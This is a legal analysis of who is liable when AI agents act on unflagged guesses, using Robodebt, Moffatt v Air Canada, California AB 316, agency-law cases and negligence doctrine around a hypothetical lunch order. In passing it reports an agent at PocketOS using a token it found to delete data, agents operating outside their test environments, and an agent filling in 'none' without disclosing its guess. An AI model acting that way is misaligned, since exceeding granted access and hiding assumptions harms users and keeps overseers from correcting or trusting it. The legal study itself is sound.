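Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, looked for people who had been overpaid welfare. The correct payment depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but tax records gave only annual totals, so the system spread each total evenly over 26 fortnights. If someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the financial year, then earned nothing and claimed benefits in the second, the system assigned them A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which they truthfully reported no income. If they could not produce old payslips or bank records, the apparent overpayment could become a debt.

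Many different patterns of fortnightly income can add up to the same annual total, so under Zhao and colleagues' test, the total leaves the income for any particular fortnight open. Australia's Federal Court reached much the same conclusion in *Amato v Commonwealth* (2019). With the government's consent, it declared that a debt based on averaged income was invalid because the information could not satisfy a decision-maker that the person owed the money.

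A class action, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth*, settled for A$112 million on top of refunds, and the court approved the settlement in 2021. A Royal Commission reported in 2023 that the scheme had been "neither fair nor legal", and in 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation. The class action had also alleged negligence, but because it settled, no court decided whether the government owed recipients a duty of care.

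The court made its declaration in *Amato* because the evidence did not support the conclusion that a debt was owed. An AI agent's guess is no better as evidence, so a business that bills a customer based on one will have the same difficulty proving the debt. But the case concerned a government's power to demand money under a statute, and it gives little help to the lunch guest, who is not disputing a debt.

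Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS that spread the income employers had reported over the weeks of a quarter and compared the result with what claimants had reported. Where the figures differed, it could issue a fraud finding with no human involved. Claimants faced heavy penalties, and the state could take money from their wages and tax refunds. When the state reviewed 22,427 of the automatic findings, 93% were wrong.

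In *Cahoo v. SAS*, claimants sued agency officials and several of the contractors behind the system, including the software company SAS. They argued that the state had taken their money without fair notice or a real chance to respond, and that the contractors had helped build a system that worked this way. In 2019 the US Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit let the due process claim against the officials go forward. This early ruling did not hold the officials or the contractors liable. In a separate case against the agency, the state agreed in 2022 to pay $20 million.

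This kind of claim applies with little change when a government uses an AI agent, because a person who loses money without a fair hearing has the same complaint whatever software produced the finding. It mostly doesn't apply to private businesses. A contractor can be held liable for violating the US Constitution only if a court treats it as acting for the state, and a vendor that sells ordering software to an event company plainly isn't.

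These systems applied a fixed rule, which also helped the claimants. Once someone exposed the averaging, every decision based on it was suspect. An AI agent may guess in one run and ask for the missing information in the next, so each person it harms may have to prove that it guessed in their case.

### The chatbot that misstated a refund policy

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and the same day Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that a customer who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket being issued. This was wrong, and the words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page of the site that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt also telephoned the airline, and an employee said the reduced fare would be about C$380 each way. There was no evidence that the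 employee mentioned whether Moffatt could claim it after travelling.

Moffatt booked flights to Toronto and back at full price and applied for the reduction on 17 November. Months of emails followed. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but pointed to the link, and the two sides could not agree on a refund.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation, one of the exceptions that allow compensation for pure economic loss. A claimant must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and carelessly made an untrue or misleading statement, and that the claimant reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because it was selling a service to a consumer.

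Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including its chatbot. It did not explain why. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took the argument to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He called this "a remarkable submission" and answered that the chatbot was simply part of the airline's website.

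Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the right information elsewhere on its website. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why that page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. The airline relied on its contract terms too, but never produced them. Moffatt won C$650.88, the difference between the price paid and the bereavement rate. Interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02.

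The ruling is well known but has limited authority. Rivers decided a small claim on documents alone. The claimant had no lawyer, and an employee represented the airline. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to a mailing list of legal scholars, Steve Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision that analysed the problem rather superficially. The finding of carelessness supports Hedley's criticism. Rivers held that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, but he did not examine how the airline had built, tested or monitored it.

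Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used. The conversation took place 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the chatbot may well have been repeating a sentence an employee had written. In a 2024 commentary also titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the Canadian lawyer Barry Sookman describes the decision as an incremental step beyond earlier law, which had focused on pre-programmed tools. It is hard to be sure the case took that step without knowing how the chatbot worked.

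The answer to the separate-entity argument should still apply to language models. Rivers thought it made no difference whether the information came from a fixed page or a chatbot, and a business chooses just as freely to put a language model on its website.

The claim itself is harder to apply here because it requires someone who relied on a statement. In the lunch example, the caterer did, since its kitchen read "none" on the form and cooked accordingly. The guest never saw the form, so they would have to bring an ordinary negligence claim. Rivers also did not need to consider how a general notice that the chatbot might be wrong would have affected the case.

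### Recent moves against the defence that the AI acted alone

California has since put the point into a statute. Section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code (AB 316), in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm from arguing that the AI caused it autonomously. The statute defines AI to include machine-based systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs, which covers AI agents. The wording is broad enough to cover the model developer, the vendor, the deployer and the user. Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's office described the law as a "simple but powerful guardrail" in *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025).

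The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted". AB 316 does not make anybody liable, so a claimant still has to prove negligence, a defective product or some other wrong. The defendant keeps every other affirmative defence and may bring evidence on causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of other people and companies, meaning their share of the blame for the loss. The Senate amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify its effect on defences and evidence, according to the California Legislature's analysis, *AB 316*.

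If California law applied to the lunch, the event company could not defend against the $60,000 claim by arguing that the AI agent had chosen "none" by itself. It could still argue that the vendor should have made the agent stop at an empty allergy field, that the office manager should have mentioned allergies, or that the guest should have asked about nuts. If a jury put 20% of the blame on the guest, the award would fall to $48,000. The company presumably could not ask the jury to assign any of the blame to the AI agent, because that would amount to the same barred defence.

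The hard cases will be about foreseeability. A defendant cannot argue that the AI did it alone but can argue that nobody could have foreseen what the AI did, and a good lawyer will try to recast the first argument as the second. Whether this works depends on how precisely the defendant must have foreseen the event. Nobody could have predicted that this AI agent would write "none" on this caterer's form, but the tests by Tzanis and Klontzas have made this type of failure known. If California courts look to the type of failure, as the Singapore judges did with Boonen's knowledge, a guess could be foreseeable even if nobody could have predicted its details.

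Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, took a similar line at a Reuters event on 25 September 2026. He criticized the habit of describing AI agents in human terms, which he saw as an attempt to shield companies from liability. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* quotes his comparison with a tool: "If someone tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it", nobody would ask what to do about the tool. Ferguson thought it too early for new laws and wanted to enforce the existing ones. His remarks do not bind any court.

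The comparison is also a poor fit for an unflagged guess. The office manager told the AI agent to order lunch, but nobody told it to declare that 40 people had no allergies. There is a good argument that whoever uses a tool should be responsible for what it does without being told to, but Ferguson's example doesn't support that argument.

He also remarked that "audit trails tell the real story". Zweifel-Keegan concludes that companies will in practice need logs of who authorized a task, which permissions the agent had and which limits applied. For the lunch, such a log would show who let the agent place orders, but it would reveal the guess only if it also recorded where the word "none" came from.

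Ferguson's record is mixed on whether the developer of a tool should be held responsible for it. Two years earlier he had opposed FTC action against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake consumer reviews, because he thought possible misuse by others did not justify penalizing the developer of a general-purpose product. Under his chairmanship, however, the FTC has reportedly opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI evaluator METR, partly over agents that operated outside their test environments.

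*Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House wants lawsuits, not new rules, to keep AI safe, although experts say US law may not cover rogue AI agents and Congress is drafting bills. Laws that require intent leave an obvious gap. The law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate subcommittee that civil and criminal hacking laws are poorly equipped for AI agents. The main federal statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires a person to access a computer intentionally. Nothing in Crane's account suggests that anyone intended the AI agent at PocketOS to use the token it found.

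## What does agency law require when instructions leave a gap?

Courts have long had to decide who pays when someone acting for another person wrongly fills a gap in their instructions. These agency law rulings are closer to the problem of an unflagged guess than the rulings on older machines are. They concern human agents, though the law also treats companies as persons, so a bank or brokerage can be in the same position as an employee running an errand.

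### When a human agent has to ask first

The Restatement of Agency is a summary of US case law by a private body of judges, practising lawyers and scholars. It isn't binding, but courts often adopt its rules. Section 44 of the second edition (1958) covers instructions that are ambiguous because of facts the human agent has no notice of. He may then act on what he reasonably believes the principal intends, even if he turns out to be wrong. But under comment c, an official note to that section, a human agent ordinarily has no authority to go ahead if he "should realize the possibility of conflicting interpretations" when he acts. He has to contact the principal and get clearer instructions.

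Under this test, a human agent who was sure of one reading and never noticed the second still loses the protection if a reasonable person would have noticed it.

The clearest application is the Arizona Court of Appeals' *Gardenhire v. Phoenix Title and Trust Co* (1970). William Gardenhire and his former wife had sold land for $18,000, with $5,000 down and the rest in monthly instalments of at least $200. Phoenix Title was the escrow agent, a neutral company that collects a buyer's payments and passes them on. Gardenhire instructed it by letter to pay his share of each monthly payment to his former wife, as support for their three children, until the buyers had paid the whole price, the children were no longer dependent, or he gave 60 days' notice. In 1963 the buyers paid off the balance early, and the company sent $9,749.31 to the former wife without consulting him. A year later Gardenhire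 discovered that the children were in foster care and tried to stop the payments, but none remained.

The letter did not deal with early repayment, although the sale contract allowed it. The company's reading was defensible, because Gardenhire had accepted that his whole share might eventually go to child support. But child support is paid monthly, and once the company had paid out everything, his right to end the arrangement was worthless. The judges held that the ambiguity was plain on the face of the documents and that the company had breached its duty to call its principal before paying. They did not decide which reading was correct. They reversed a judgment that had favoured the company.

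The Supreme Court of Missouri's *R. Rowland & Co. v. Leahy* (1978) better illustrates the losses that can follow when nobody asks what an instruction means. In July 1972 David Leahy told a stockbroker, Leonard Betz, to buy him 1,000 shares of Occidental Petroleum when the market opened. Trading in the shares had stopped. Betz placed the order before it resumed, so the purchase went through at 18¼, the "pool" price at which a specialist matched all the waiting orders. Leahy testified that he had wanted Betz to wait until trading resumed and then pay the going price. By the time a secretary telephoned Leahy, the shares were trading at 16. He refused to pay, so the brokerage sold the shares on 7 August for 13¼ and sued him for the loss.

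The judges held that Betz should have seen that the order could be read two ways. By acting without asking, he "took the risk", and the firm had to bear the loss. On 1,000 shares, the fall from 18¼ to 13¼ was $5,000 before commission. About $2,250 of that came from the choice of reading. If Betz had bought at 16, as Leahy wanted, Leahy would still have been down $2,750 by 7 August. The firm bore that part too, because under comment c Betz had no authority to act at all, so the purchase was never Leahy's.

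A human agent is in a much stronger position if he has told the principal how he reads the instructions. In *Smith v. Union Savings & Loan Ass'n* (Supreme Court of Colorado, 1935), a Wyoming lender with a loan on Colorado land sent B. T. Smith, who handled the local side, a cheque for $551.60 to clear taxes and city charges. Smith paid the arrears and the instalments then due but left later instalments of the paving and sewer charges unpaid. After the borrowers defaulted, the lender sued him for $427.62, arguing that he had not followed its instructions. Smith had written more than once that he would pay what fell due by the end of 1931, and the lender never corrected him. The court found the instructions ambiguous and his reading reasonable, so the lender bore the loss. The letters were evidence and not a separate defence, but they made it very hard for the lender to argue that Smith should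 have asked.

### The English version of the rule

English law began with a more forgiving rule. In *Ireland v Livingston* (1872), a Liverpool merchant ordered 500 tons of sugar from agents in Mauritius, adding that 50 tons more or less did not matter. The agents could find only about 400 tons within his price limit and shipped that. He refused the shipment because he had wanted a full cargo. The House of Lords decided for the agents because they had acted in good faith on an interpretation the order allowed. A New York court took the same approach in *Kinnear v. Powell*, explaining that a principal who wrote an ambiguous instruction cannot "disown and dishonor the act of the agent" because he meant something else.

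The agents in Mauritius had an excuse for not asking, because a question took weeks to reach Liverpool and waiting could mean losing the sugar. Faster communication has weakened that excuse. In *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC* (2023), the UK Supreme Court confirmed that a human agent who honestly and reasonably misreads an instruction does not break the contract. It also quoted a 1983 judgment by Robert Goff, who thought that if an ambiguity is obvious on the face of a document, "it may well be right" to ask before acting if time permits, especially with modern communications. An AI agent can send a message at any hour, so it will seldom have the excuse of slow communication, though the person who has to answer may not be available right away.

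"May well be right" is softer than the American comment, and English judges have disagreed about when the duty to ask arises. The court in *Philipp* recalled a 1920s case in which a customer telegraphed his bank to stop a cheque. He gave the right payee and amount but the wrong cheque number, and the bank paid the cheque. The Court of Appeal held that the mismatch should have prompted the bank to ask him. The House of Lords did not doubt that the bank owed a duty of care, but held that the bank had not breached it on these facts. An AI agent that finds a record matching two details out of three is in much the same position as the bank, and a lawyer could cite either court on whether it should have asked.

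The duty to ask applies only when instructions are unclear. Mrs Philipp instructed her bank to send money to people who turned out to be fraudsters, and argued unsuccessfully that the bank should have questioned her. Hausfeld's *The Supreme Court determines the Quincecare duty's capacity* quotes the court's reason, which was that if the customer gives a clear instruction, "no inquiries are needed to clarify or verify what the bank must do". The duty therefore gives little help to a user who clearly told an AI agent to do something foolish.

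### Authority, care and the duty to inform

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006) addresses much of the question of gaps in instructions through its definition of actual authority. A human agent has actual authority if, when he acts, he reasonably believes from what the principal has communicated that the principal wants him to do so. Under the test for a reasonable reading, which Open Casebook's *Agency Law* reproduces, the human agent must follow any meaning he knows the principal gives the words. If he knows of none, he must read them as a reasonable person in his position would, given the context.

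*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) discusses two further duties that matter here. A human agent must act with the care, competence and diligence that agents normally use in similar circumstances. The agent must also make a reasonable effort to tell the principal facts that the agent knows or should know, if the principal would want them or if they are material to the agent's duties.

Suppose a human assistant had placed the lunch order. Section 44 applies only by extension, because the office manager's instruction didn't mention allergies and so wasn't ambiguous about them. The assistant had actual authority to do whatever was necessary or incidental to ordering lunch, which includes filling in the caterer's form. But no reasonable assistant would think the office manager wanted them to declare, without checking, that none of the 40 people had an allergy, so the assistant had authority to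 order the food but not to make that declaration.

The assistant would also have broken the duty to inform by reporting only that lunch was booked, because any office manager would want to know that nobody had asked the guests about allergies. This would be a breach even if the guess had turned out to be right, although there would then be no loss to claim for.

If the form had asked whether the napkins should be white or cream, the assistant could have picked one. The look-or-ask standard has no exception for trivial points, but agency law does, because what a principal would reasonably want depends on the stakes. Kolt notes that asking for clarification burdens the principal and can defeat the purpose of delegating. A court would have to weigh that burden, in this case one message, against the risk of a serious reaction.

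### Approving the result afterwards

A principal can approve an unauthorized act afterward, which lawyers call ratification. The law then treats the act as if it had been authorized from the start, and the principal can lose the right to complain about it.

Approval counts only if the principal knows what they are approving. The Ninth Circuit's *Ratification*, a model jury instruction from the federal appeals court for the western United States, requires "a conscious and affirmative decision" made with full knowledge of all relevant events. If the office manager replies "great, thanks" and pays the invoice, she has approved the lunch order but not the entry "none", because she doesn't know it exists.

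If an AI agent never discloses its guesses, a deployer that accepts its orders approves only the results it can see. This weakens a defence that vendors are likely to try, which is that the deployer approved the way the agent fills in forms by accepting a thousand earlier orders. A vendor that wants to rely on a customer's approval therefore has good reason to make the agent's assumptions visible.

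Ignorance does not always protect the principal. The American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third Agency* describes a case in which a business escaped responsibility for another company's breach of telephone-marketing law because it did not know of the breach and had no information that would have led a reasonable person to investigate. But if the caterer had emailed the office manager a confirmation with the line "Allergies: none", a reasonable person who had never asked the guests would have wondered where that came from. Paying the bill without questioning it might well count as approval.

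Silence can also count as agreement if the principal knows about the deal. In the High Court of Australia's *International Paper Co. v. Spicer* (1906), human agents had made a contract that, on one reading of their appointment, would stand unless the principals objected. A jury could infer that the principals had agreed if they didn't object within a reasonable time. A principal who hasn't heard of a guess can't object to it, so their silence doesn't suggest that they agreed to it.

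Ratification also faces a technical obstacle when the agent is an AI. In the telephone-marketing case, the court held that a business cannot ratify the acts of someone who was not its agent and did not claim to be. If software cannot be a legal agent, strictly nobody can ratify what it does. A court would probably not let a company keep 40 lunches on that ground, but it might have to rely on contract law to prevent it.

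### Who owes the caterer $1,200?

Apparent authority exists to protect third parties such as the caterer, who cannot know what the office manager said or left out. It arises when a third party reasonably believes that someone has authority to act for the principal, and that belief is traceable to something the principal said or did. If the event company had a human booking clerk whose orders it always paid for, the caterer could rely on the next order of the usual kind, even if the company had privately told the clerk to stop.

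An ordinary lunch for 40 hardly needs the doctrine of apparent authority, because somebody asked for it. The doctrine matters more if the AI agent mistakenly orders 400 meals, for $12,000. If the company has regularly paid for large orders that the agent placed, the caterer has reason to believe this one is genuine. If the previous order was for 30 meals, the caterer has reason to call and check. But apparent authority depends on what somebody believed, and if the caterer's website accepts orders automatically, nobody there formed a belief about the order.

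American legislation largely avoids this problem. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model law that every state except New York has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that someone uses to act or respond without a person reviewing each step. Under section 14, electronic agents can form a contract with each other even if no individual knew of their actions or reviewed the terms. They can also form contracts with individuals. In their official comments, the drafters foresaw that AI might one day let such programs act autonomously, and left courts free to interpret the definition accordingly.

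Section 14 allows the contract to exist but does not identify whose contract it is. The drafters' comments on the Act treat software as a tool, whose user is generally responsible for what it produces. Their reason, that a tool has no will of its own, fits a vending machine better than an AI agent. A better reason here is that the event company chose to let the AI agent place orders in its name.

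The event company therefore very probably owes the caterer $1,200. It set up the AI agent to place orders of this kind, the caterer supplied what the form described, and the false entry about allergies came from the event company's side. The office manager who used the agent does not owe the money, because she was acting for her employer and the order was not in her name or her employer's. What her employer owes the event company depends on their own contract.

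The result could change if the event company was buying on the client's behalf without telling the caterer. The client would then be an undisclosed principal, and the caterer might be able to claim from it too. Under the third Restatement, an undisclosed principal cannot rely on private limits that a third party would not reasonably have expected. So a client that had privately set a $1,000 limit could still have to pay the full $1,200.

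Section 10 of UETA gives limited relief for errors. An individual who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's electronic agent can avoid the consequences if the system gave no chance to prevent or correct it. The individual must also promptly report the mistake, take reasonable steps to return what they received, and not have benefited from it. If the office manager had typed 400 instead of 40 into the caterer's automated form, and no confirmation screen had appeared, she might have been able to cancel before the food arrived. The rule does not cover a mistake by the AI agent, because the AI agent is not an individual. A business that has an AI agent place its orders therefore loses a protection that its own staff would have had.

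Section 10 leaves other errors to the ordinary law of mistake. American courts can be more generous than the Singapore majority was to Quoine, because they can undo a bargain if the other side merely had reason to know of the mistake or if enforcing the bargain would be unconscionable. They are much less generous to a party that knew its information was incomplete and went ahead regardless. If a company wanted to cancel 400 meals ordered by an AI agent that never checked the headcount, the caterer would argue that the agent had knowingly acted on incomplete information. It is an open question whether a company "knows" about a gap that only its software encountered.

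### Software cannot compensate anyone

The main objection to using any of these rules is that an AI agent is not an agent in the legal sense. The law professor Kleinberger (2011) called the label "electronic agent", used in a related model law on software contracts, oxymoronic under agency law. The third Restatement defines agency as a relationship between persons, in which one agrees to act on the other's behalf and under the other's control. Its official commentary treats a computer program as its user's instrument, even when the program malfunctions in a way nobody anticipated.

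The objection makes little difference for the caterer, because a business has to pay for what it orders through a tool, just as it would if it had ordered through a clerk.

The objection is much more serious between the principal and the agent. The Singapore Court of Appeal (2016) described the usual pattern in a dispute about a letter of credit, which is a bank's promise to pay a seller once it has the right documents. If the bank appointed to check the documents wrongly accepts faulty ones, the issuing bank is still bound to the seller but can claim against the bank that made the mistake. Gardenhire had a claim against the escrow company for the same reason. If an AI agent had sent his money to his former wife, he would have had no such claim against the software.

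Losing that claim matters more to a business that replaces an outside professional with an AI agent than to one that replaces a junior employee. If the event company's own clerk had typed "none", the company could in theory have sued the clerk, but employers seldom sue their staff and few clerks have $60,000 to spare. A principal can, however, expect an escrow company or a brokerage to pay.

Some scholars conclude that agency law should serve as a guide, not a direct source of liability. Kolt uses it to identify familiar problems, such as an agent that knows more than its principal or has to interpret vague instructions, but says expressly that he does not apply it directly to AI agents. He also doubts that its tests fit AI agents well, since it is unclear how to determine what an AI agent "knows" or "should know".

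That doubt weakens the rule in comment c less than it first seems to. "Should realize" refers to what a reasonable person would have noticed, so a court could ask whether the conflict was visible in the information the AI agent had. The conflict was visible in Zhao and colleagues' reservation tests when the search reported two matches, but not when the tool hid the second.

Kolt would divide liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to put it right. For the lunch, that favors holding the vendor and the event company liable rather than the office manager, because the vendor could have made the AI agent stop at the empty field and the event company let the agent submit forms without review. This is a proposal for what the law should be, and the Restatement's definition of agency includes neither factor. Kolt also quotes a warning against applying the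 existing rules too literally. A principal's liability for an agent's wrongs depends partly on control, so a business could try to reduce its liability by controlling its AI agent less.

*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2026), by law professor Desai and computer scientist Riedl, likewise argues against applying agency law directly. They treat the law as a specification of harms that engineers should prevent. Much of their solution relies on application programming interfaces (APIs), through which software sends requests to other systems. An API can immediately refuse a request that exceeds an agent's authority, which they consider arguably stronger than legal discipline, since a human agent may face a lawsuit only later.

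The evidence only partly supports them. The server check in Zhao and colleagues' retail test worked this way, but Railway's API let the PocketOS deletion through, and the caterer's form encouraged the guess by requiring an entry. An interface can require an answer without being able to check whether it is true. Better engineering also does not determine who pays when it fails.

### Could the vendor take the human agent's place?

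The vendor is a company, so it can agree to act for others and pay compensation if it does the job badly. If the law treated the vendor as the deployer's agent, with the software as the vendor's instrument, the deployer would regain much of the missing protection. It could then argue, as Gardenhire did, that its agent should have asked.

Lee (2025) argues in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals* that the companies that design, build and market AI agents are "shadow principals", with a persistent and largely hidden influence over what an agent does while it is supposedly acting for the user. In Lee's view, agency law lacks adequate tools for dealing with these companies and should be adapted rather than abandoned.

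Her description fits the unflagged guess well. The office manager chose the task and the event company chose the permissions, but neither decided how the AI agent would treat an empty field. Trinh and colleagues' training experiment showed how much a developer can influence such behaviour. But "principal" is an awkward label when the aim is compensation. A principal ordinarily has to honour the deal, and nobody would expect the model developer to pay for the lunch. The event company needs somebody who owes it the duties of an agent.

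To fill that role, the vendor would have to agree to act on the deployer's behalf and under the deployer's control. Agreement can be implied from conduct. In the letter-of-credit case, Bank of India argued that it had never agreed to act for Indian Bank, but the judges inferred its consent because it had taken in the documents and dealt with the seller. Bank of India had told the seller that it accepted no liability, but this did not help because it had never told Indian Bank. A vendor's denial is harder to dismiss because it usually appears in the contract with the deployer.

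Control is the greater obstacle to treating the vendor as the deployer's legal agent. A deployer can tell the AI agent what to order, but it usually cannot tell the vendor how to train or redesign it. A legal agent also owes its principal loyalty, including a duty not to help the principal's competitors, and a vendor may sell the same product to all of the deployer's local competitors. A vendor that merely licenses software looks like a supplier. The case for agency is stronger if the vendor runs the system itself and does a job the deployer would otherwise have given to an outside firm, such as handling all its purchasing.

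*Mobley v. Workday* is the best-known American case on whether a software vendor can be its customers' agent. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening software, and all of them rejected him. He sued Workday, alleging that its tools discriminated by race, age and disability. The federal statutes he relied on apply to employers and their agents. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal district court in San Francisco, let him proceed with the claim that Workday was the employers' agent. Mobley alleged that the employers had handed over part of a traditional hiring task, rejecting some applicants and advancing others. Judge Lin contrasted this with software that applies an employer's own criteria by rote.

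That contrast helps anyone harmed by a guess. An AI agent that enters "none" without evidence is not applying anybody's criteria, so the vendor cannot easily argue that it was carrying out the customer's orders. Judge Lin also saw no good reason to treat decisions by software differently from decisions by people, because doing so could let employers avoid discrimination law by automating.

But Mobley was a job applicant suing under statutes that expressly mention agents, and the lunch guest has no such statute. The event company would be a principal suing its own agent, and the ruling did not consider what Workday owed the employers. The ruling was also preliminary. It addressed whether Mobley's allegations could support a claim and did not find Workday liable. In May 2025 Judge Lin let the age claim proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over, again without deciding whether the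 tools discriminated.

If a court did extend this reasoning to a deployer's claim, it would have to apply comment c to the vendor. No one at the vendor saw the caterer's form, so the court could sensibly ask only what the vendor's engineers should have realized when they designed an AI agent that could submit a form without knowing the answers, not what they should have realized when the agent filled it in. The Singapore judges similarly considered the programmer's state of mind. Here, though, the court would be judging the engineers' failure to provide for a gap rather than a price one of them had chosen.

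## When is it negligent to let an AI agent act on a guess?

Agency law largely settles liability for the caterer's $1,200 bill, but it does little to help the guest who ate the nuts, because the guest hired nobody and signed nothing. To recover the $60,000 in negligence, the guest must prove a duty of care, a breach of that duty, causation and a kind of loss that the law compensates.

Software cannot be legally negligent, so the guest has to show that a person made a careless decision. Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that a court should ask whether the developer acted reasonably in releasing a model, not whether the model acted reasonably. The answers can differ. If a search tool hides a second reservation, as some did in Zhao and colleagues' tests, and an AI agent cancels the visible one, the tool's builder may be at fault even though the agent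 acted reasonably.

Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), argue that because AI programs have no intentions, the law should hold them to objective standards of behaviour. In practice, this means holding the people who design, deploy and use them to a duty of reasonable care. Applying an objective standard to the software itself is harder. Some scholars would compare its error rate with that of careful humans doing the same job. Ramakrishnan objects that this becomes circular once most of a profession relies on one model, because the model's error rate is then the profession's. For example, if nearly every office ordered lunch through the same AI agent, writing "none" without checking would be the normal way to fill in the form.

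### Who owes the guest a duty of care?

*Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) quotes the American rule that people ordinarily owe a duty of reasonable care when their conduct creates a risk of physical harm. English law starts from *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), as does *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) in its discussion of AI agents. Under that case, people must take reasonable care to avoid acts that they can foresee would be likely to injure their "neighbour". The event company is ordering food for 40 people, so it would struggle to deny that it owes them a duty in either country. The vendor and the model developer are less directly involved in the meal and could more easily argue that they owe no duty.

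The fullest guidance on that argument in England is the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's legal statement of 7 July 2026. A team of barristers drafted the statement, which covers unintentional harm and does not bind courts. Tom Whittaker, who sat on the expert group that supported the drafting, adds in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that it is neither legal advice nor a proposal for reform. The Taskforce rules out vicarious liability (an employer's liability for an employee's wrongs) for the AI system itself, but Whittaker points out that an employer can still be liable when an employee misuses AI.

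Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the Taskforce statement that matters most for an unflagged guess: a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for harm from an AI system acting autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". Because the test is whether that kind of act was unforeseeable, the guest would not have to show that anybody foresaw this particular entry on this particular form. Liability also depends heavily on how closely somebody supervised the system, or should have.

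Another passage is more cautious. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the Taskforce accepts that at higher levels of autonomy, courts may find it difficult to hold AI providers liable without developing the existing law. This fits awkwardly with the first passage, which the guest's lawyer would quote. The vendor's lawyer would quote this one, and no English judge has yet chosen between them.

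The Taskforce is more definite about the supply chain. It says the maker of a narrow application, such as a tool that helps radiologists read scans, may owe a duty if it knew or should have known that errors were likely, hard for users to detect and likely to cause harm. An ordering agent that reports only "lunch is booked" fits this description well, because the office manager cannot see the false entry. The developer of a general-purpose model is unlikely to owe a duty for uses that it could not foresee or that others had not tested enough. That protection looks weaker if the developer advertises its model for running agents, since it could then easily foresee the model filling in order forms.

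The Taskforce also thinks a developer may be more likely to have assumed a duty if it has already issued updates to deal with risks. So if the vendor had released a fix that made the agent stop at blank medical fields, the guest could cite it as a reason the vendor owed them a duty of care. A&O Shearman find this surprising, because it seems to penalize vendors for improving their products. But they note that withholding an update could itself be a breach, and makes an injury more likely.

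Being careful is no defence to the breach of some duties in English law. A hospital, for example, must keep its patients safe and cannot pass that duty to a supplier. If its AI agent entered "no allergies" on a patient's meal order, the hospital could be liable even if it had taken every reasonable step. It would then have to seek a contribution from the vendor. The lunch guest would need a comparable relationship to rely on such a duty, and attending a client's event probably doesn't create one.

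Claimants face another obstacle in some American states, where judges consider foreseeability when deciding whether a duty exists at all, so a claim can fail before a jury hears the facts. Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, considers this the most urgent point for reform. He wants courts to accept in general that autonomous agents may injure people through misalignment, malfunction or misuse, and to leave the details of each case to later stages. He argues that developers choose to build systems whose behaviour is hard to predict because those systems perform better, so they shouldn't benefit from the unpredictability. Silent guessing is a good example of such a choice, since Trinh and colleagues reduced it in one model by changing the training rewards. Abungu limits the proposal to personal injury, so it would help the guest but not a business that lost money.

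### Whose decision was careless?

The vendor decided what its AI agent does when it cannot fill in a required field, whether to test the agent on forms with missing information, and whether to investigate complaints. Law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that claimants would probably have to prove carelessness in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. He considers this requirement hard to meet while norms for reasonable AI safety are still forming (*Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*).

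A vendor's promises about what its product can do may raise the standard of care. Kolt notes that agency law judges human agents partly by any special skill they have, which suggests holding a specialized AI agent to a higher standard than a general-purpose one. A product sold for catering orders, for example, should handle allergies. But Kolt worries that well-resourced developers would respond by selling only general-purpose agents, leaving the specialized ones to companies less able to make them safe.

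The event company let the agent submit orders without review. As an event business, it knows why caterers ask about allergies, and a single trial order with no allergy information would have exposed the problem. The Taskforce considers professionals likely to be negligent if they use a new AI system without checking that it suits the task, or if they don't oversee its output at all. The same points are relevant to what a reasonable event planner would do, even though event planning isn't a profession like medicine or law.

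The negligence claim against the office manager is the weakest. "Order lunch for 40" is a normal instruction, and most people would expect whoever took it to ask about missing details. The claim would be stronger if she knew about the nut allergy, or if she had seen the agent fill in "none" before and said nothing.

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, reaches a similar division by sorting each harmful step into one of three types, based on how the user and the AI agent interacted. The user may have controlled the software step by step, the user may have set a goal and left the means to the agent, or the agent may have drifted into pursuing something the user never asked for. The lunch belongs to the second type, which Yao compares to hiring an independent contractor. A person who specifies only the result generally isn't liable for the contractor's methods, so responsibility would tend to fall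 on the vendor or deployer that left the agent unconstrained. No court has adopted this scheme, and the comparison is imperfect because an AI agent, unlike a human contractor, cannot be sued.

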